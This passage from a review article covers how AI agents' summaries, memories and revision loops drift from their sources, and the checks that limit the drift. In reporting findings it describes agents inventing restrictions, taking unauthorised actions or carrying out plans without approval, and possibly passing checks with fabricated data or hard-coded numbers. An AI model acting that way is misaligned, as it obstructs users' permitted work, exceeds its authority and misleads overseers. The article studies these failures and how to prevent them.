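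One line in the agents' instructions seems to have caused many of the invented restrictions. It said some actions need approval, without saying which. Chu replaced it with a sentence explaining where requirements come from, and the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent on a fresh set of tasks. Agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before. It is less clear whether the invented restrictions affected what the next agent did. A planned test found no significant effect, and a later one found a fragile effect.

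### Claims that lose their source

A summary can also preserve a claim word for word but leave out who made it. Suppose an agent reads a document that says the user lives in Seattle. If its memory records only the claim, the agent can't later tell whether it came from the document or the user. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this authority collapse.

The researchers created 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user stated a fact, preference or decision. In the other, the same content came from a source that could not settle the matter, such as an outside document or the assistant's own suggestion. Seven models then turned the histories into memories, using seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from popular memory systems.

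In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some claims gained authority that their source did not have. The one exception avoided this error by storing none of the test claims from unauthorised sources. On average, the error affected 17.8 per cent of unauthorised claims, including the many that the models left out. The models stored only 26 per cent of the unauthorised claims, and about two-thirds of those stored appeared more authoritative than they were.

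Instructions greatly affected how often the models gave claims too much authority. When the researchers told the models to keep the relevant passage, the models stored 84 per cent of the unauthorised claims and gave too much authority to 56 per cent of all such claims. When the researchers also told them to preserve who had made the claim, how certain it was and whether the user had agreed, the models stored almost as many but made the error in only 10 per cent of cases. The models could evidently keep track of sources but often didn't unless told to.

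Dropping "according to a document" from a claim is a form of overstatement. Recording the assistant's suggestion as the user's decision goes further, because the memory describes a decision that never took place. Either error can affect what an agent does. When Zhan and colleagues gave agents memories without sources and a task that depended on those memories, the agents took an unauthorised action in 50 per cent of cases on average.

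The experiment covered only one round of memory writing. In a longer loop, the next summary would start from a bare statement about the user, and a check against the previous version would reveal no error.

### Unusual facts replaced by familiar ones

A model can also replace information in a text with what it learned in training. *When Less is More* (2026) examines this in compressors, models trained to turn a text into a short series of numerical codes from which a second model reconstructs it. In one example, a large compressor turned a blue-banded bee into a honey bee. In another, a white strawberry became red. The paper calls this knowledge overwriting.

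The researchers measured this using passages that contradict common knowledge, such as a text in which Einstein was born in France. They compressed each passage and asked about the altered fact. The table shows results for texts compressed to a sixteenth of their length. Word overlap measures how closely the reconstructed text matches the wording of ordinary web texts, where 1 is a perfect match.

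| Compressor | Parameters | Word overlap | Correct answers about altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3 billion | 0.81 | 82% |
| Llama | 90 billion | 0.86 | 65% |
| Qwen | 4 billion | 0.86 | 83% |
| Qwen | 32 billion | 0.85 | 67% |

The largest Llama compressor reproduced more of the wording than the smaller one but fewer of the surprising facts, so choosing by overlap scores alone would have led to the wrong model. Under the strongest compression, however, compressors with 3 or 4 billion parameters did best, and the smallest did about as badly as the largest.

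The result fits the theory of iterated learning, in which expectations replace lost information. It is harder to apply to agents' written summaries, because a model writing in words can copy an unusual name exactly, while these compressors had to encode it as numbers. The experiment also involved only one compression. It is still unknown whether larger models overwrite more facts when they repeatedly write ordinary summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 readily reported that it no longer had a fact, which suggests that larger models need not do so.

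### Evidence from systems in use

Users of coding agents have described similar problems. Woolford and Suzuki collected complaints about compaction, including several bug reports about Claude Code from 2025 and 2026. Users reported that after compaction an agent revived approaches they had rejected, redid finished work or confused who had said what. In an October 2025 report, a user complained that Claude had carried out its plan without approval after an automatic compaction.

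These complaints resemble what the experiments found, especially the confusion about sources and the unsupported permissions. They don't show how often compaction introduces errors, because people seldom file a report when compaction goes well or when they miss an error. Users may also blame compaction for a fault that has another cause.

Developers can find memory errors that users can't see. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes two faults discovered when a team turned an experimental agent memory into a product. The system merges lessons from earlier tasks into general guidelines and keeps a count of the support for each. An early version of the merging step copied only certain fields into the new record, so the support count was lost. The other fault made the system count a lesson twice whenever the model repeated that lesson's number during a merge.

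The second fault overstated how much support guidelines had, even if their wording had not changed. The model's repetition triggered it, but ordinary program code miscounted the support. An experiment that examined only the text of the memories would have missed both faults. The team now compares the total support before and after every merge.

Simulations leave out much of what determines the harm in practice. In DELEGATE-52, nobody checks the ledger for 20 interactions, whereas a real bookkeeper might notice a wrong total after the third, or might never give a model that job. People also correct drafts from memory and add facts of their own, which can repair earlier errors or introduce new ones. An altered amount may also matter far more in a tax return than in a rough budget.

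Measuring this drift would require logs of the original document, every later version and the changes people made themselves. A reviewer could then trace a wrong figure to the round where it first appeared and see how long it went unnoticed. People usually file bug reports much later, when they see the result.

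## Checking each revision against the source

Evidence-locked prompts and provenance records discourage a model from writing unsupported claims. A grounding check looks for the ones it has written anyway.

### From a sentence to a verdict

For example, a charity's notes might say that attendance at its homework club rose from 20 children to 26 in a year. A model revises this to say that attendance "rose by 30 per cent in six months, to 26 children, thanks to the new tutors". The first step in checking the revision is to split it into claims: attendance rose by 30 per cent, the rise took six months, attendance reached 26 children, and the new tutors caused the rise.

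The checker then looks for evidence on each claim. It can read a page of notes in full, but it has to search a long report or the web, and a poor search makes a sound claim look unsupported. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), a comparison of two ways to answer questions from documents, the judge first saw passages that a program had cut short. This affected 128 of the 132 cited claims from one system and none of the 241 from the other, so the researchers rescored the claims with the full passages.

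The next step is to judge each claim against the evidence. *LLMpedia* (2026), which tests encyclopaedia articles that a model writes from its own knowledge, uses three verdicts. The evidence supports a claim if it states or directly implies it, and refutes a claim if it says something incompatible. Otherwise the evidence is insufficient. The charity's notes support the final figure of 26 and the 30 per cent, which follows from 20 and 26. They refute "six months", and they are insufficient for the claim about tutors, whom they don't mention. The prompt in *LLMpedia* states that failing to mention a claim is not the same as refuting it, because a judge without this rule tends to confuse the two.

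The distinction affects the last step, in which the program repairs or removes the claim. Evidence that refutes a claim usually includes the correction, so "six months" can become "a year". If the source doesn't mention the tutors, it provides no correction, and the program can search elsewhere, delete the claim or mark it as unverified. If it only prompts the model to improve the sentence, the model may replace one unsupported claim with another.

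### New evidence or a second opinion

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built an early system that applies these steps to text from any model. PaLM, a large Google model, turns the text into questions, and a program runs each question through Google Search and picks the most relevant passage. PaLM then compares the answer implied by the text with the answer implied by the passage. If they disagree, it edits the text to agree with the passage, changing as little as possible. One text included the claim that an Indian pay commission had submitted its report in 2016. The search found a page that dated the report to November 2015, and the system changed only the year.

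An older editing model, EFEC, received the same evidence and cut that text to one sentence, which said only that the commission dated from 2014. The sentence was fully supported but omitted most of the content. Huang uses this comparison to argue that a test of revision should measure both how much support the text gained and how much of the original survived. On answers to factual questions, EFEC raised the share of fully supported sentences by 12.9 percentage points and preserved the original intent in 16 per cent of cases. Gao and colleagues' system raised that share by 8.0 points and preserved the intent in 90 per cent of cases.

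Even so, the evidence fully supported only 28 to 43 per cent of the sentences after revision, depending on the task. One reason is that the system tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. Some of these claims need no source, such as the claim that video games require electricity, but others are made up.

The search can also introduce errors. In one case, the text correctly gave NBC as the network that aired a television series from 1988 to 1992. The system found a page inviting people to watch the series on MeTV, a channel that shows repeats, and changed NBC to MeTV. The wording of the search also affects what it finds. The researchers found an article supporting the claim that California produces the most peaches when they searched for that claim, but found a newer article naming South Carolina when they asked which state produces the most.

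*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses no outside evidence. The model writes a draft, lists questions that would test its claims, answers them, and revises the draft where the answers disagree with it. In the better versions of the method, the model answers each question without seeing the draft, which is the remedy the snowballing experiments suggested.

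In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago. In a similar test with the model Llama 65B, only about 17 per cent of the names in its lists were right, but it answered about 70 per cent of the individual questions correctly. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, which models tended to answer with yes whether or not the fact was right.

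On short biographies, the method raised Llama 65B's FActScore from 55.9 to 71.4 per cent, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate that unsupported facts per biography fell by about half, from 7.3 to 3.5, while supported ones fell only slightly, from 9.3 to 8.8. Much of the gain came from a separate step in which the model explicitly compared each answer with the draft. Without that step, the score reached only 63.7 per cent.

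This kind of second opinion helps when the model has information that its draft doesn't reflect, as it did about Clinton's birthplace. It cannot help with the charity's notes if the model no longer has them. Huang makes the general point that a revision's value "depends on what the second pass knows that the first did not".

In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) tested whether a model would look up missing information before answering. Qwen3-32B received a small table of candidates and had to say whether exactly one of them qualified. One relevant entry was missing. The instructions said that missing meant unknown, and the model could look up the entry with one tool call. In 33 of 512 responses, it named a candidate without looking it up.

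Bronder then resumed each of these 33 conversations three times from the same point, with tool replies that differed by a single character. The model withdrew its answer in all 33 cases when the reply showed that it was unjustified, and kept it every time when the reply confirmed it. A reply with no information about the entry changed none of the answers, so another turn alone had no effect. The tasks were artificial, and a second model, Gemma 4, always looked up the entry, so there was nothing to repair.

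An earlier experiment in the same paper shows why such a check should test whether an answer is supported rather than whether it is true. In 64 cases with a missing entry, Qwen gave 21 unsupported answers, of which 11 happened to be right. A program whose only information was that the evidence was incomplete made the model look up the entry in all 21 cases. The model then corrected the 10 wrong answers and kept the other 11, which the evidence now supported.

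### A recent checker for news summaries

Xie and Ni (2026) combine new evidence with opinions from several models in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*. In each round, Qwen-Plus extracts up to ten claims from a summary. For each claim, the system collects the first 2,000 characters of the original article, the opening sections of three Wikipedia articles and up to five web search results. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat then rate how strongly this evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 for full support to 1 for full contradiction.

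If a claim's average rating is above 0.5, Qwen-Plus writes down what is wrong with it and what the evidence supports instead, then changes only the incorrect words. The loop ends when no claim scores above 0.5, or after three rounds. Most summaries needed one or two rounds.

The test covered 100 news summaries. The system left all 43 accurate ones unchanged, which is a strength because many editors are criticized for rewriting good text. The other 57 each contained a small planted error, such as a wrong name or date. A model raised their average factuality score only from 67 to 69 out of 100 after revision. A separate entailment model's estimate that they contradicted the correct version fell only from 72 to 69 per cent, so most of the errors must have remained.

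Xie and Ni also compare their overall score of 82 with 60 for a version of the system by Gao and colleagues. This is weak evidence that correction helps, because the 60 comes from another paper and the uncorrected summaries already scored 81. Three human evaluators rated the corrected summaries 4.08 for reliability on a five-point scale, compared with 3.72 for the uncorrected ones. That gain is surprisingly large, given that the system had left most summaries unchanged.

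The scoring rule may explain why the system corrects so little. If one model rates a claim 0.9 (almost certainly wrong) and the other rates it 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the claim stays. The scale also has no clear place for a claim that the evidence doesn't mention, so the rule suits contradicted facts better than invented additions. When neither model can give a valid rating, the program assigns 0.5, which is also too low to trigger a correction.

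### How often checkers are wrong

Checkers make both possible mistakes, passing unsupported claims and flagging supported ones. Balanced accuracy gives the two equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims passed + share of unsupported claims caught) ÷ 2

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested their own checker on 29,320 claims that people had compared with documents. It scored 79.5 per cent, where guessing scores 50 per cent on average. This matched the best single model on the public leaderboard in November 2026. Two commercial models that the checker uses each passed about 89 per cent of supported claims but caught only about 67 per cent of unsupported ones.

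Combining models helped moderately. The full system beat the first two models by 1.7 and 2.2 points, but on a sample of claims it did not clearly beat its third and strictest model alone. Agreement between models was more useful for identifying which verdicts to trust. The first two models both rated a fifth of the claims as supported with high confidence, and they were right about 98.7 per cent of these.

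An estimate of how much a system fabricates can depend heavily on the checker. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examines 2,000 claims by Reddit Answers, which answers questions using Reddit posts. A small model trained for checking flagged 28.8 per cent of the claims as unsupported, and a general language model flagged 11.0 per cent. Only 8.7 per cent were flagged by both. Both models flagged the most claims in answers about finance, so comparisons between topics may be more reliable than the overall rates.

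A checker can also give different verdicts on the same request. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* repeated its checking requests and found that 10 to 14 per cent of the verdicts changed. The overall rates moved by up to four points, enough to hide a small change between two rounds of a revision loop.

### One changed word in a rewritten passage

Revision makes checking harder because a judge has to notice the few harmful changes among many harmless ones. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, measured this by planting one stronger or more exact word in each of 80 passages. For example, "often" became "always", or "roughly 1.5 percent" became "exactly 1.5 percent".

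Four models then judged whether the new version preserved the meaning of the original. In the first condition, the planted change was the only difference. In the second, a model had also reworded the rest of the passage but kept the altered sentence word for word. In the third, the judges saw the same reworded passage with a short checklist of things to compare, including qualifications, frequency, scope and cause. The table shows how many of the altered passages each judge wrongly approved.

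| Judge | Planted change only | Rest of passage reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

Among passages with a valid verdict in both conditions, rewording raised the rate of wrongful approval by 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the judge. The checklist then lowered it by 24 to 76 points.

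The judges sometimes noticed the change but approved the passage anyway. In one source, the claim was that people often mistake familiarity for understanding. DeepSeek rejected the version in which only "often" had become "always", but it approved the passage when the rest was reworded too, describing the difference as a "minor" shift that did not alter the overall meaning. With the checklist, it rejected the same reworded passage. Part of the problem was therefore the standard the judge applied, since a general question about meaning allowed it to approve a passage that kept the gist even if the certainty had changed.

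The checklist may also have made the judges stricter about everything. The only acceptable versions in the test were copies of the original with a heading added, so nobody knows how many good paraphrases the checklist would reject. One judge, GLM, approved fewer of those copies with the checklist than without it. The rewording also introduced other possible changes in 20 of the 24 passages that Kaliutau reviewed. These changes gave the judges more reasons to reject a passage, so the high approval rates without the checklist are more worrying, but some rejections with the checklist may have had nothing to do with the planted word. All four judges were fairly small or fast models, and stronger ones may do better.

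### Recomputing numbers

A loop that relies on a reviewer's score has a related problem, because the score may barely change even when the review mentions an error. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, had three Claude models review 60 recent research papers. In one version of each paper, they changed five numbers to contradict the rest of the text. More than nine in ten reviews of that version quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For two of the three models, that drop is smaller than the typical difference between two scores for the same unchanged paper.

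The count includes numbers that a reviewer merely repeated in its summary, so a reviewer that quoted a number did not necessarily notice that it was wrong. Either way, a loop that keeps the highest-scoring version would do little to correct these numbers.

Nguyen and Bagci propose recomputing each number instead. Whenever an agent writes a number in a paper, it also writes a recipe, a few lines of code that calculate the number from the raw data. A program reruns the recipe after every edit and compares the result with the text:

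difference between recipe result and printed number ≤ ½ × 10^(−number of decimal places)

If the number printed in the paper is 84.8 per cent and the recipe gives 81.8421, the difference is almost 3, far more than the permitted 0.05, and the program sends the agent the calculated value. The recipe has to read data files that existed before the writing session, and it must not contain the printed number. Otherwise the agent could pass the check by making up a data file or writing code that just returns that number.

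A simpler method is to look for the printed number among the stored results. This works badly when an agent calculates something new, because a correct result may not appear in any file, while a wrong one may match an unrelated value by chance. In a random sample of 300 numbers that agents had added or changed while revising papers, two strong models agreed that 13 were wrong. The lookup found one of these errors, and recomputation found 12. Each method also flagged about one in nine of the correct numbers.

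*Beyond fabrication* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with lookups. When researchers accepted any number that appeared somewhere in an agent's files, only 94 of 127 accepted claims came from the result they described. A stricter automatic checker certified only 23 per cent of all claims, though most of the rest were supported. When that checker and Claude Opus 5.5 both accepted a claim, they were right in 51 of 52 cases. So even when a strict check is good at confirming claims, failing it can be a poor reason to delete one.

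Recomputation can confirm that a calculation gives the printed number, but not that the agent chose the right calculation. One paper reported 14 data series, and the recipe counted 14 entries, but two were variants of others, so the correct count for the sentence was 12. In a sample that people had recalculated by hand, recomputation found 14 of 16 errors, a separate audit by Claude Opus 5.5 found 12, and together they found all 16.

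It also mattered whether the check ran automatically. Nguyen and Bagci planted up to six errors in each of 24 papers and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise them once. An average of 3.1 errors per paper remained without a check, and 3.0 remained when the check was optional. When the check ran automatically after every edit, no errors remained, even if the instructions told the agent not to weaken the paper's headline results. These conditions were favourable because every planted error concerned a number that already had a correct recipe. The agents also added fewer new numbers when they had to write recipes, about 13 per paper instead of 31, which may help or hurt depending on what the paper needs.

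### Acting on correct feedback

Sonnet fixed its numbers as soon as it received the right values, but with other models and tasks, correct feedback does not always lead to a correct revision. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks that a program can check exactly, such as writing a text with a set number of words and certain phrases. After each draft, the program listed every remaining fault. If a draft was 12 words too long, for instance, the model received an instruction to cut 12 words. It had up to eight revisions to succeed.

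Average success ranged from 17.4 per cent for the small model Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time, while the much larger Qwen3 32B succeeded 56.0 per cent of the time, so size does not fully explain the differences. Large differences remained when models started from the same draft, so they were not due only to the quality of the first attempt.

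In 79 to 90 per cent of failed runs, depending on the type of task, the model produced an exact copy of an earlier draft. Roughly half to 70 per cent of failed runs ended with three identical drafts in a row, although the program was still reporting faults.

Removing the earlier drafts and feedback from the conversation often helped the models write something new, but it improved their final success much less. In the main experiment, it made Llama 3.1 8B 42 percentage points more likely to write a different draft on its next attempt after repeating one, but raised its success rate by only 11 points.

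The success rates for hitting an exact word count don't carry over to factual corrections, because that task is awkward for a language model and deleting an unsupported sentence should be easier. But a factual correction can also fail, or damage other parts of the text. In *VERITYGATE* (2026), models describe structured data and get one chance to repair claims that fail a set of checks. After the repair, the average number of verified claims per text had fallen by 0.71 for a Llama model and 0.47 for a Claude Sonnet model, with no clear change for a third. The Llama model seems to have become more cautious and said less. A loop therefore needs to check the repaired text again.

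### How misses add up

The following calculation uses invented numbers. Each round of a loop adds ten claims, three of them unsupported. A checker misses 20 per cent of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10 per cent of supported ones, and the program deletes everything it flags. After one round, the averages are

unsupported claims left = 3 × 0.2 = 0.6

supported claims left = 7 × 0.9 = 6.3

Checking reduces the share of unsupported claims among the new ones from 30 to about 9 per cent, but it also removes 0.7 supported claims. If the checker looks only at new claims, any unsupported claim it misses stays in the text. It misses another 0.6 in every round, so after five rounds the text contains three, as many as a single round would have added without a check.

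The table compares this with a checker that goes through the whole text each round. The table assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent, so if it misses a claim in one round, it still has the usual 80 per cent chance of catching it in the next.

| What the checker reads | Unsupported after 1 round | Unsupported after 10 | Supported after 10 | Unsupported share after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
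| Nothing | 3 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| New claims only | 0.6 | 6 | 63 | 9% |
| The whole text | 0.6 | 0.75 | 41 | 2% |

Checking the whole text in every round keeps the number of unsupported claims below one, but each check can also delete good claims. By the tenth round, it has deleted 22 more good claims than checking only the new claims. Looking for further evidence before deleting a claim would save some of the good ones.

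Real checkers may do worse. At the rates Hobbs and Hinson report for two of their models, about one unsupported claim would get past the checker per round, instead of 0.6. A checker that looks only at added sentences will also miss a revision that deletes "may" from an existing sentence.

The benefit depends on what share of the new claims are unsupported. If the share is only one in a hundred, as might happen when a model just polishes a text, the same checker would remove 0.8 unsupported claims and 9.9 supported ones out of every hundred. Deleting flagged claims automatically would then do more harm than good, and it would be better to recheck them.

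The most doubtful assumption is that a checker's mistakes are independent from one round to the next. If a checker misses a claim because it sounds plausible, it will probably miss it again. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, 86 to 90 per cent of the verdicts stayed the same when requests were repeated. If a checker always repeated its verdict on a claim, checking the whole text every round would leave exactly as many unsupported claims as checking only the new claims. A different kind of check, such as a recalculation or a person comparing the text with the original document, would then be more likely to find the remaining errors than another pass by the same model.

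## Keeping revisions close to the original and deciding when to stop

A grounding check misses some of the unsupported claims that a revision adds, so it helps if the revision adds fewer of them. To anchor revisions to the original, the program running the loop can show the model the source in every round, let it edit only named passages, or restore the earlier version when an edit fails a check. The stopping rule matters too, because each extra round can damage the text.

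### Showing the source in every round

A model that can reread the source can restore a fact that an earlier round lost. Few experiments isolate this advantage. Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026) come close in *AEGIX PULSE*, which tests their company's system for writing social media posts. A model revised the same posts in response to the same feedback, either seeing only the post and the feedback or also seeing the original task, a profile of the brand and notes on its style.

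An AI judge rated the revisions made with the extra context 0.29 points higher on a five-point scale for keeping to the task. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24), and human reviewers did not consistently find the same effect. The model revised each post only once, so even the revisions made without the context started from a post based on it. The original should matter more after several rounds, because the latest version may have drifted from it by then.

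A model may also neglect a source in its prompt. GPT-4 mistranslated the Yoruba sentence about the diabetic mice even though every prompt included it. Making the model cite the passage behind each change might help. Shi and Li (2026) tested this in *MemMend* on answers to questions about long conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol had the relevant records in every condition but had to cite them in only half. Requiring citations did not clearly improve the answers or reduce unsupported additions. Their program could confirm that a cited passage existed, but not that it supported the claim.

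### Editing only named passages

Shi and Li's program also shows how to enforce local editing. The model proposes up to three replacements, each quoting a phrase that occurs exactly once in the current answer. The program swaps those phrases and leaves everything else unchanged. In one case, the edit replaced "Nature" with the more specific "Sunsets". If the model makes two invalid proposals, the program keeps the old answer.

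In the same experiment, Shi and Li compared these local edits with rewriting the whole answer. Local editing brought the wording 0.8 points closer to the correct answers on a 100-point scale, but an AI judge's ratings showed no clear difference. Another model audited 250 of the questions and found unsupported additions in only 1.2 to 1.8 per cent of cases with either method. GPT-5.6 Sol seldom invented anything when it had the records in view and a short answer to revise, so there were few fabrications for local editing to prevent.

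Unrestricted revision did much more harm in another of their tests, on 451 questions about records of earlier computer tasks. The model first answered 183 correctly. When it then revised every answer freely, it corrected 3 wrong answers and made 34 right ones wrong. When it reviewed every answer but could make only local edits, it ended with 185 right, so reviewing every answer did not itself cause the harm. The local editor also had an explicit option to change nothing and rules about what counted as a fault, so the small size of the edits may not fully explain the better result.

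*Reviser* (2026) compares small models trained on the same examples either to edit a text or to rewrite it. On sentences that needed more neutral wording, the rewriting models changed words they should have kept. They scored 49 and 57, depending on their size, on a measure that rewards keeping, adding and deleting the right words. The editing models scored 67 and 69, and copying the sentence unchanged scored 69. The rewriting models were better at correcting grammar, so editing does not suit every kind of revision.

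A program that enforces local editing is more reliable than an instruction to edit locally. Chen and colleagues gave their research agents editing plans that tied every deletion, insertion or change to a short quotation from the report and banned rewriting whole sections. OpenAI's agent still damaged some points it should have left alone. It had to carry out the plan itself, and no program prevented it from changing other passages.

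### Local repair or a new version

In *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026), Zou, Horvitz and colleagues compared repairing parts of a summary with writing a new one. They had Llama 3 8B, a small model, summarise the first half of a text, then revealed the rest. A detector picked out words in the summary that might now be wrong, and the program blanked them. Given the full text, a masked diffusion model then filled the blanks. This type of model can fill gaps anywhere in a text using the words on both sides. For comparison, Llama wrote a new summary from the full text.

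One set of texts, DialogSum, consists of everyday conversations, and the early summaries usually remained accurate. The other, StreamSum, consists of invented news stories in which later reports overturn earlier ones. In one example, the figures rise from 1,800 battery fires and three deaths in the early reports to 2,140 fires and eight deaths in the later ones. The table gives the average share of each summary that changed and an automatic score for how well the full text supports the summary, where 1 is best.

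| Texts and method | Share of summary changed | Support score |
|---|---|---|
| DialogSum, early summary | – | 0.851 |
| DialogSum, local repair | 9% | 0.879 |
| DialogSum, new summary | 77% | 0.826 |
| StreamSum, early summary | – | 0.543 |
| StreamSum, local repair | 31% | 0.690 |
| StreamSum, new summary | 87% | 0.860 |

GPT-5.6 Terra also audited the DialogSum summaries. Local repair added an average of 0.33 unsupported claims per summary, compared with 0.49 for a new summary. But local repair left an average of 0.63 outdated claims, compared with 0.04 for a new summary. Local repair is therefore the better choice on these texts only if adding an unsupported claim is worse than leaving an outdated one.

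On StreamSum, the new summaries were clearly better. One of the researchers checked ten examples by hand without knowing which method had produced each summary. The early summaries contained an average of four unsupported claims, the repaired ones 2.4 and the new ones none. When later reports reverse the outcome of a story, several claims have to change together, and changing a few words at a time can leave some of the outdated claims in place.

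Further tests suggest that the choice of words to blank was not the main reason for the gain on DialogSum. When the program blanked random words in the same summaries, the diffusion model still achieved about four-fifths of the improvement. The researchers had steered this model toward wording close to the source, which probably helped. Small edits can also introduce errors. When Llama filled the detector's blanks instead, the support score rose slightly, but GPT-5.6 Terra rated only 21 per cent of those summaries fully supported, compared with 56 per cent of the untouched ones.

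It also helped to leave good summaries alone. The DialogSum result in the table comes from repairing only the quarter of summaries that the detector ranked as most in need of repair. Repairing every summary lowered the score from 0.879 to 0.858.

### Going back to an earlier version

Rollback means restoring an earlier version after a failed edit. The program has to save each version and decide which changes to undo. *PaperJury* (2026), a system for revising research papers, keeps a journal of every edit so that it can undo an edit if a later check fails. Its reviewers then start a new review of the current paper instead of continuing from their earlier comments.

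*Science or Slop?* provides the clearest test of rollback. Its system looks for weak connections between the parts of a paper, such as a table that no other section mentions or a later section that repeats the introduction. It gives the editor, Claude Haiku 4.5, the location of each problem and advice on repairing it. The editor quotes a passage and supplies a replacement, much as in Shi and Li's program.

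Claude Sonnet 5 checks the edits against the manuscript and records, and the program then restores the previous round's version of every changed paragraph that Sonnet does not explicitly approve. If a paragraph contains one good change and one unsupported change, the program undoes both.

The researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. They measured how much the revised papers still differed from human-written ones on these weaknesses. They also counted the rounds that failed a preservation check, for instance by losing a number from the original or adding or removing a cited work.

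| Version of the system | Remaining distance from human papers | Rounds that broke a check |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and locations, without review | 0.11 | 23% |
| Review, without advice or locations | 0.30 | 17% |
| Full system | 0.17 | 0% |

Review with rollback prevented the broken checks, but only when combined with specific guidance on what to edit. It also gave up some improvement, since the version without review came closer to the human papers. Part of that advantage may not be real. A similar system without review removed a repeated sentence and its four citations, which improved the repetition score but lost the credit to earlier work. The full system removed the repetition but kept the citations.

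The preservation checks cover numbers, citations, cross-references and length. An invented explanation that affects none of these would pass, so a round with no failed checks may still have added unsupported claims.

A program also needs a rule for choosing between two imperfect versions. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) gives one for translating ordinary mathematics into a form that a computer can check. If the new version does no better with the proof-checking program, it replaces the kept version only if it passes at least one check that the kept version failed and introduces no new failures. Before counting a failure as new, the method rechecks the kept version in case the checker missed the same fault there.

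Applied to prose, this rule would reject a rewrite that corrects two unsupported claims but adds one, even though the total falls. A loop that accepts such rewrites can keep replacing old errors with new ones. Under the rule, every accepted change shortens the list of faults, so the changes must eventually end. This holds only if the checker always returns the same result for the same claim, which checkers based on language models often don't.

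### What anchoring costs

Anchoring preserves the source's mistakes as well as its facts. If the charity's notes say that 26 children attend the homework club but the register lists 28, a loop anchored to the notes will keep 26, and rollback will undo a correct change to 28. The preservation checks in *Science or Slop?* have this weakness, because a round fails if any number from the original paper disappears, even a misprint. Anchoring each number to the underlying data is safer, and Nguyen and Bagci do this by recomputing it.

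Anchoring can also block changes that a poor draft needs. Shi and Li tested their method on 200 questions about dialogues that they had not used to develop it. Three rounds of full revision scored 30.5 out of 100 for completeness, compared with 22.0 for selective local editing. On their main set of questions, the same full revision had lowered the overlap with the correct answers from 63 to 48 points, while local editing had raised it to 67.

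The quality of the starting answers may explain the contrast. In the main test they were mostly good, so a full revision could damage more than it could improve. In the new dialogues they lacked much of the required information. The local editor also left many of those answers unchanged, which partly explains its lower score.

A program that permits only a few replacements also rules out restructuring, such as moving a paragraph or merging two sections, which can improve a report without changing any claim. The writer could restructure first and then check the whole text against the source, since comparing matching passages no longer works once they have moved.

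### Counting rounds, edits and points

A fixed number of rounds is the simplest stopping rule and the only common one that guarantees that revision ends. Because the rule doesn't depend on the text, revision may stop while errors remain or continue after the last useful change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that gets three attempts to pass each kind of check on a change to its instructions. If all three fail, the program restores the last version known to work.

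Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, treat the number of rounds as an economic choice. In simplified form, their rule is to continue while

value of a full score × expected gain in score > cost of another round

If scores run from 0 to 1, a perfect result is worth $1, and a round of revision costs one cent, another round is worthwhile only if it is expected to raise the score by more than 0.01. Gains shrink as the score rises, so this rule amounts to stopping once the score passes a threshold.

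They tested it on 50 programming tasks with three models. Code that failed its tests scored zero, and code that passed was scored on speed and memory use. Over ten rounds, most of the improvement came in the first three or four, while the cost rose steadily. Their rule gave better value than earlier stopping rules. The loop also kept the best code so far, so a bad round could waste money but couldn't make the final result worse.

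That protection depends on a reliable score, and prose can't be tested by running it, as code can. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a model's ratings of a summary. In every round, the model receives the source document and rates the summary from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The loop stops when the lowest rating reaches a set level, so a high rating for clarity can't make up for a low one for accuracy. If the loop reaches its round limit first, it returns the version whose lowest rating was highest, which may not be the last version.

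Human evaluators preferred the refined summaries in 89 per cent of cases. The original summaries were poor, so a fresh attempt might have improved many of them too. A rule based on ratings also misses any error that the critic misses, and repeated revision can make this worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* warns that a loop of retries can "converge on the grader rather than on the task".

Wu and colleagues suggest stopping when edits become small and the length stops changing. This rule needs no critic and suits polished abstracts, which settled within a few rounds. But a stable text can still contain an invented claim or be missing a hedge from the original.

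### Letting the model decide

In Stroganov's experiment, models rewrote their own instructions and differed in how they used the freedom to stop. Each model could try out a draft in test conversations, then adopt it, discard it or declare the work finished. Runs normally ended after 20 versions if the model did not stop sooner.

Stroganov also tested whether the changes had any effect when the models were asked to make better versions of themselves. He took questions the models had used in their own tests and generated answers under the old and new instructions. The same model, following the old instructions, then chose the better answer. It compared each pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times. The table shows how many comparisons had each outcome.

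| Model | Runs in which it stopped | Drafts it discarded | New version better | Old version better | No consistent choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
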